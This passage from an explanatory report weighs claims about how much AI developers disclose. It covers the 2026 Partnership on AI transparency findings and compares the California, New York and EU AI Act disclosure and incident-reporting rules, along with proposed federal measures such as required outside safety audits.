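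Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which reviewed 13 developers, found a similar mix: the public had more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but nobody outside the companies could tell how common serious incidents and other harms were. Developers reported some security incidents and child sexual abuse material, but the extent of most other misuse remained unknown. After the 2025 index, disclosure therefore improved on usage and stayed poor on training data, compute and harm, so it did not fall across the board.

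### What the law required

Axios was right that in April 2026 no federal law required AI developers to publish information about how they train or test their models. But "zero transparency" was wrong as a statement about the companies themselves, because federal securities law made Anthropic publish its accounts six months later.

Axios also wrote that there were "no meaningful requirements" to disclose how models are trained. California and the European Union already required public summaries of training data. These summaries fall far short of a full list, so whether Axios was right depends on what counts as "meaningful".

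| Law | In force | What developers must publish | What they must tell officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, frontier AI | January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| California, training data | January 2026 | A summary of the data used to train generative AI | Nothing |
| New York, frontier AI | January 2027 | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
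| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | A summary of training data | Technical documentation on request, and serious incidents for the most powerful models |

California's frontier law is the one that most directly requires AI companies to disclose more as they grow. Its fullest duties apply to companies that develop very large models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Anthropic's revenue was below that line in 2024 and far above it in 2025. Companies with these duties must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about such risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

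New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, but it had not taken effect as of early December 2026. In the European Union, developers have until August 2027 to publish training data summaries for models released before August 2025, such as Claude 4. Wan and colleagues expected the European rule to raise training data scores in the next edition of the index, and they wrote their questions to match the rule's official template.

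The federal position had also begun to change by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft, but none had passed. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

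An audit or a government test can make a model safer even if the public learns nothing from it. Partnership on AI warned that, under new laws and voluntary commitments, companies increasingly give information to officials in private. This already happens with training compute. Ritchie pointed out that companies have to know the number for regulatory reporting, so they could publish it the same day.
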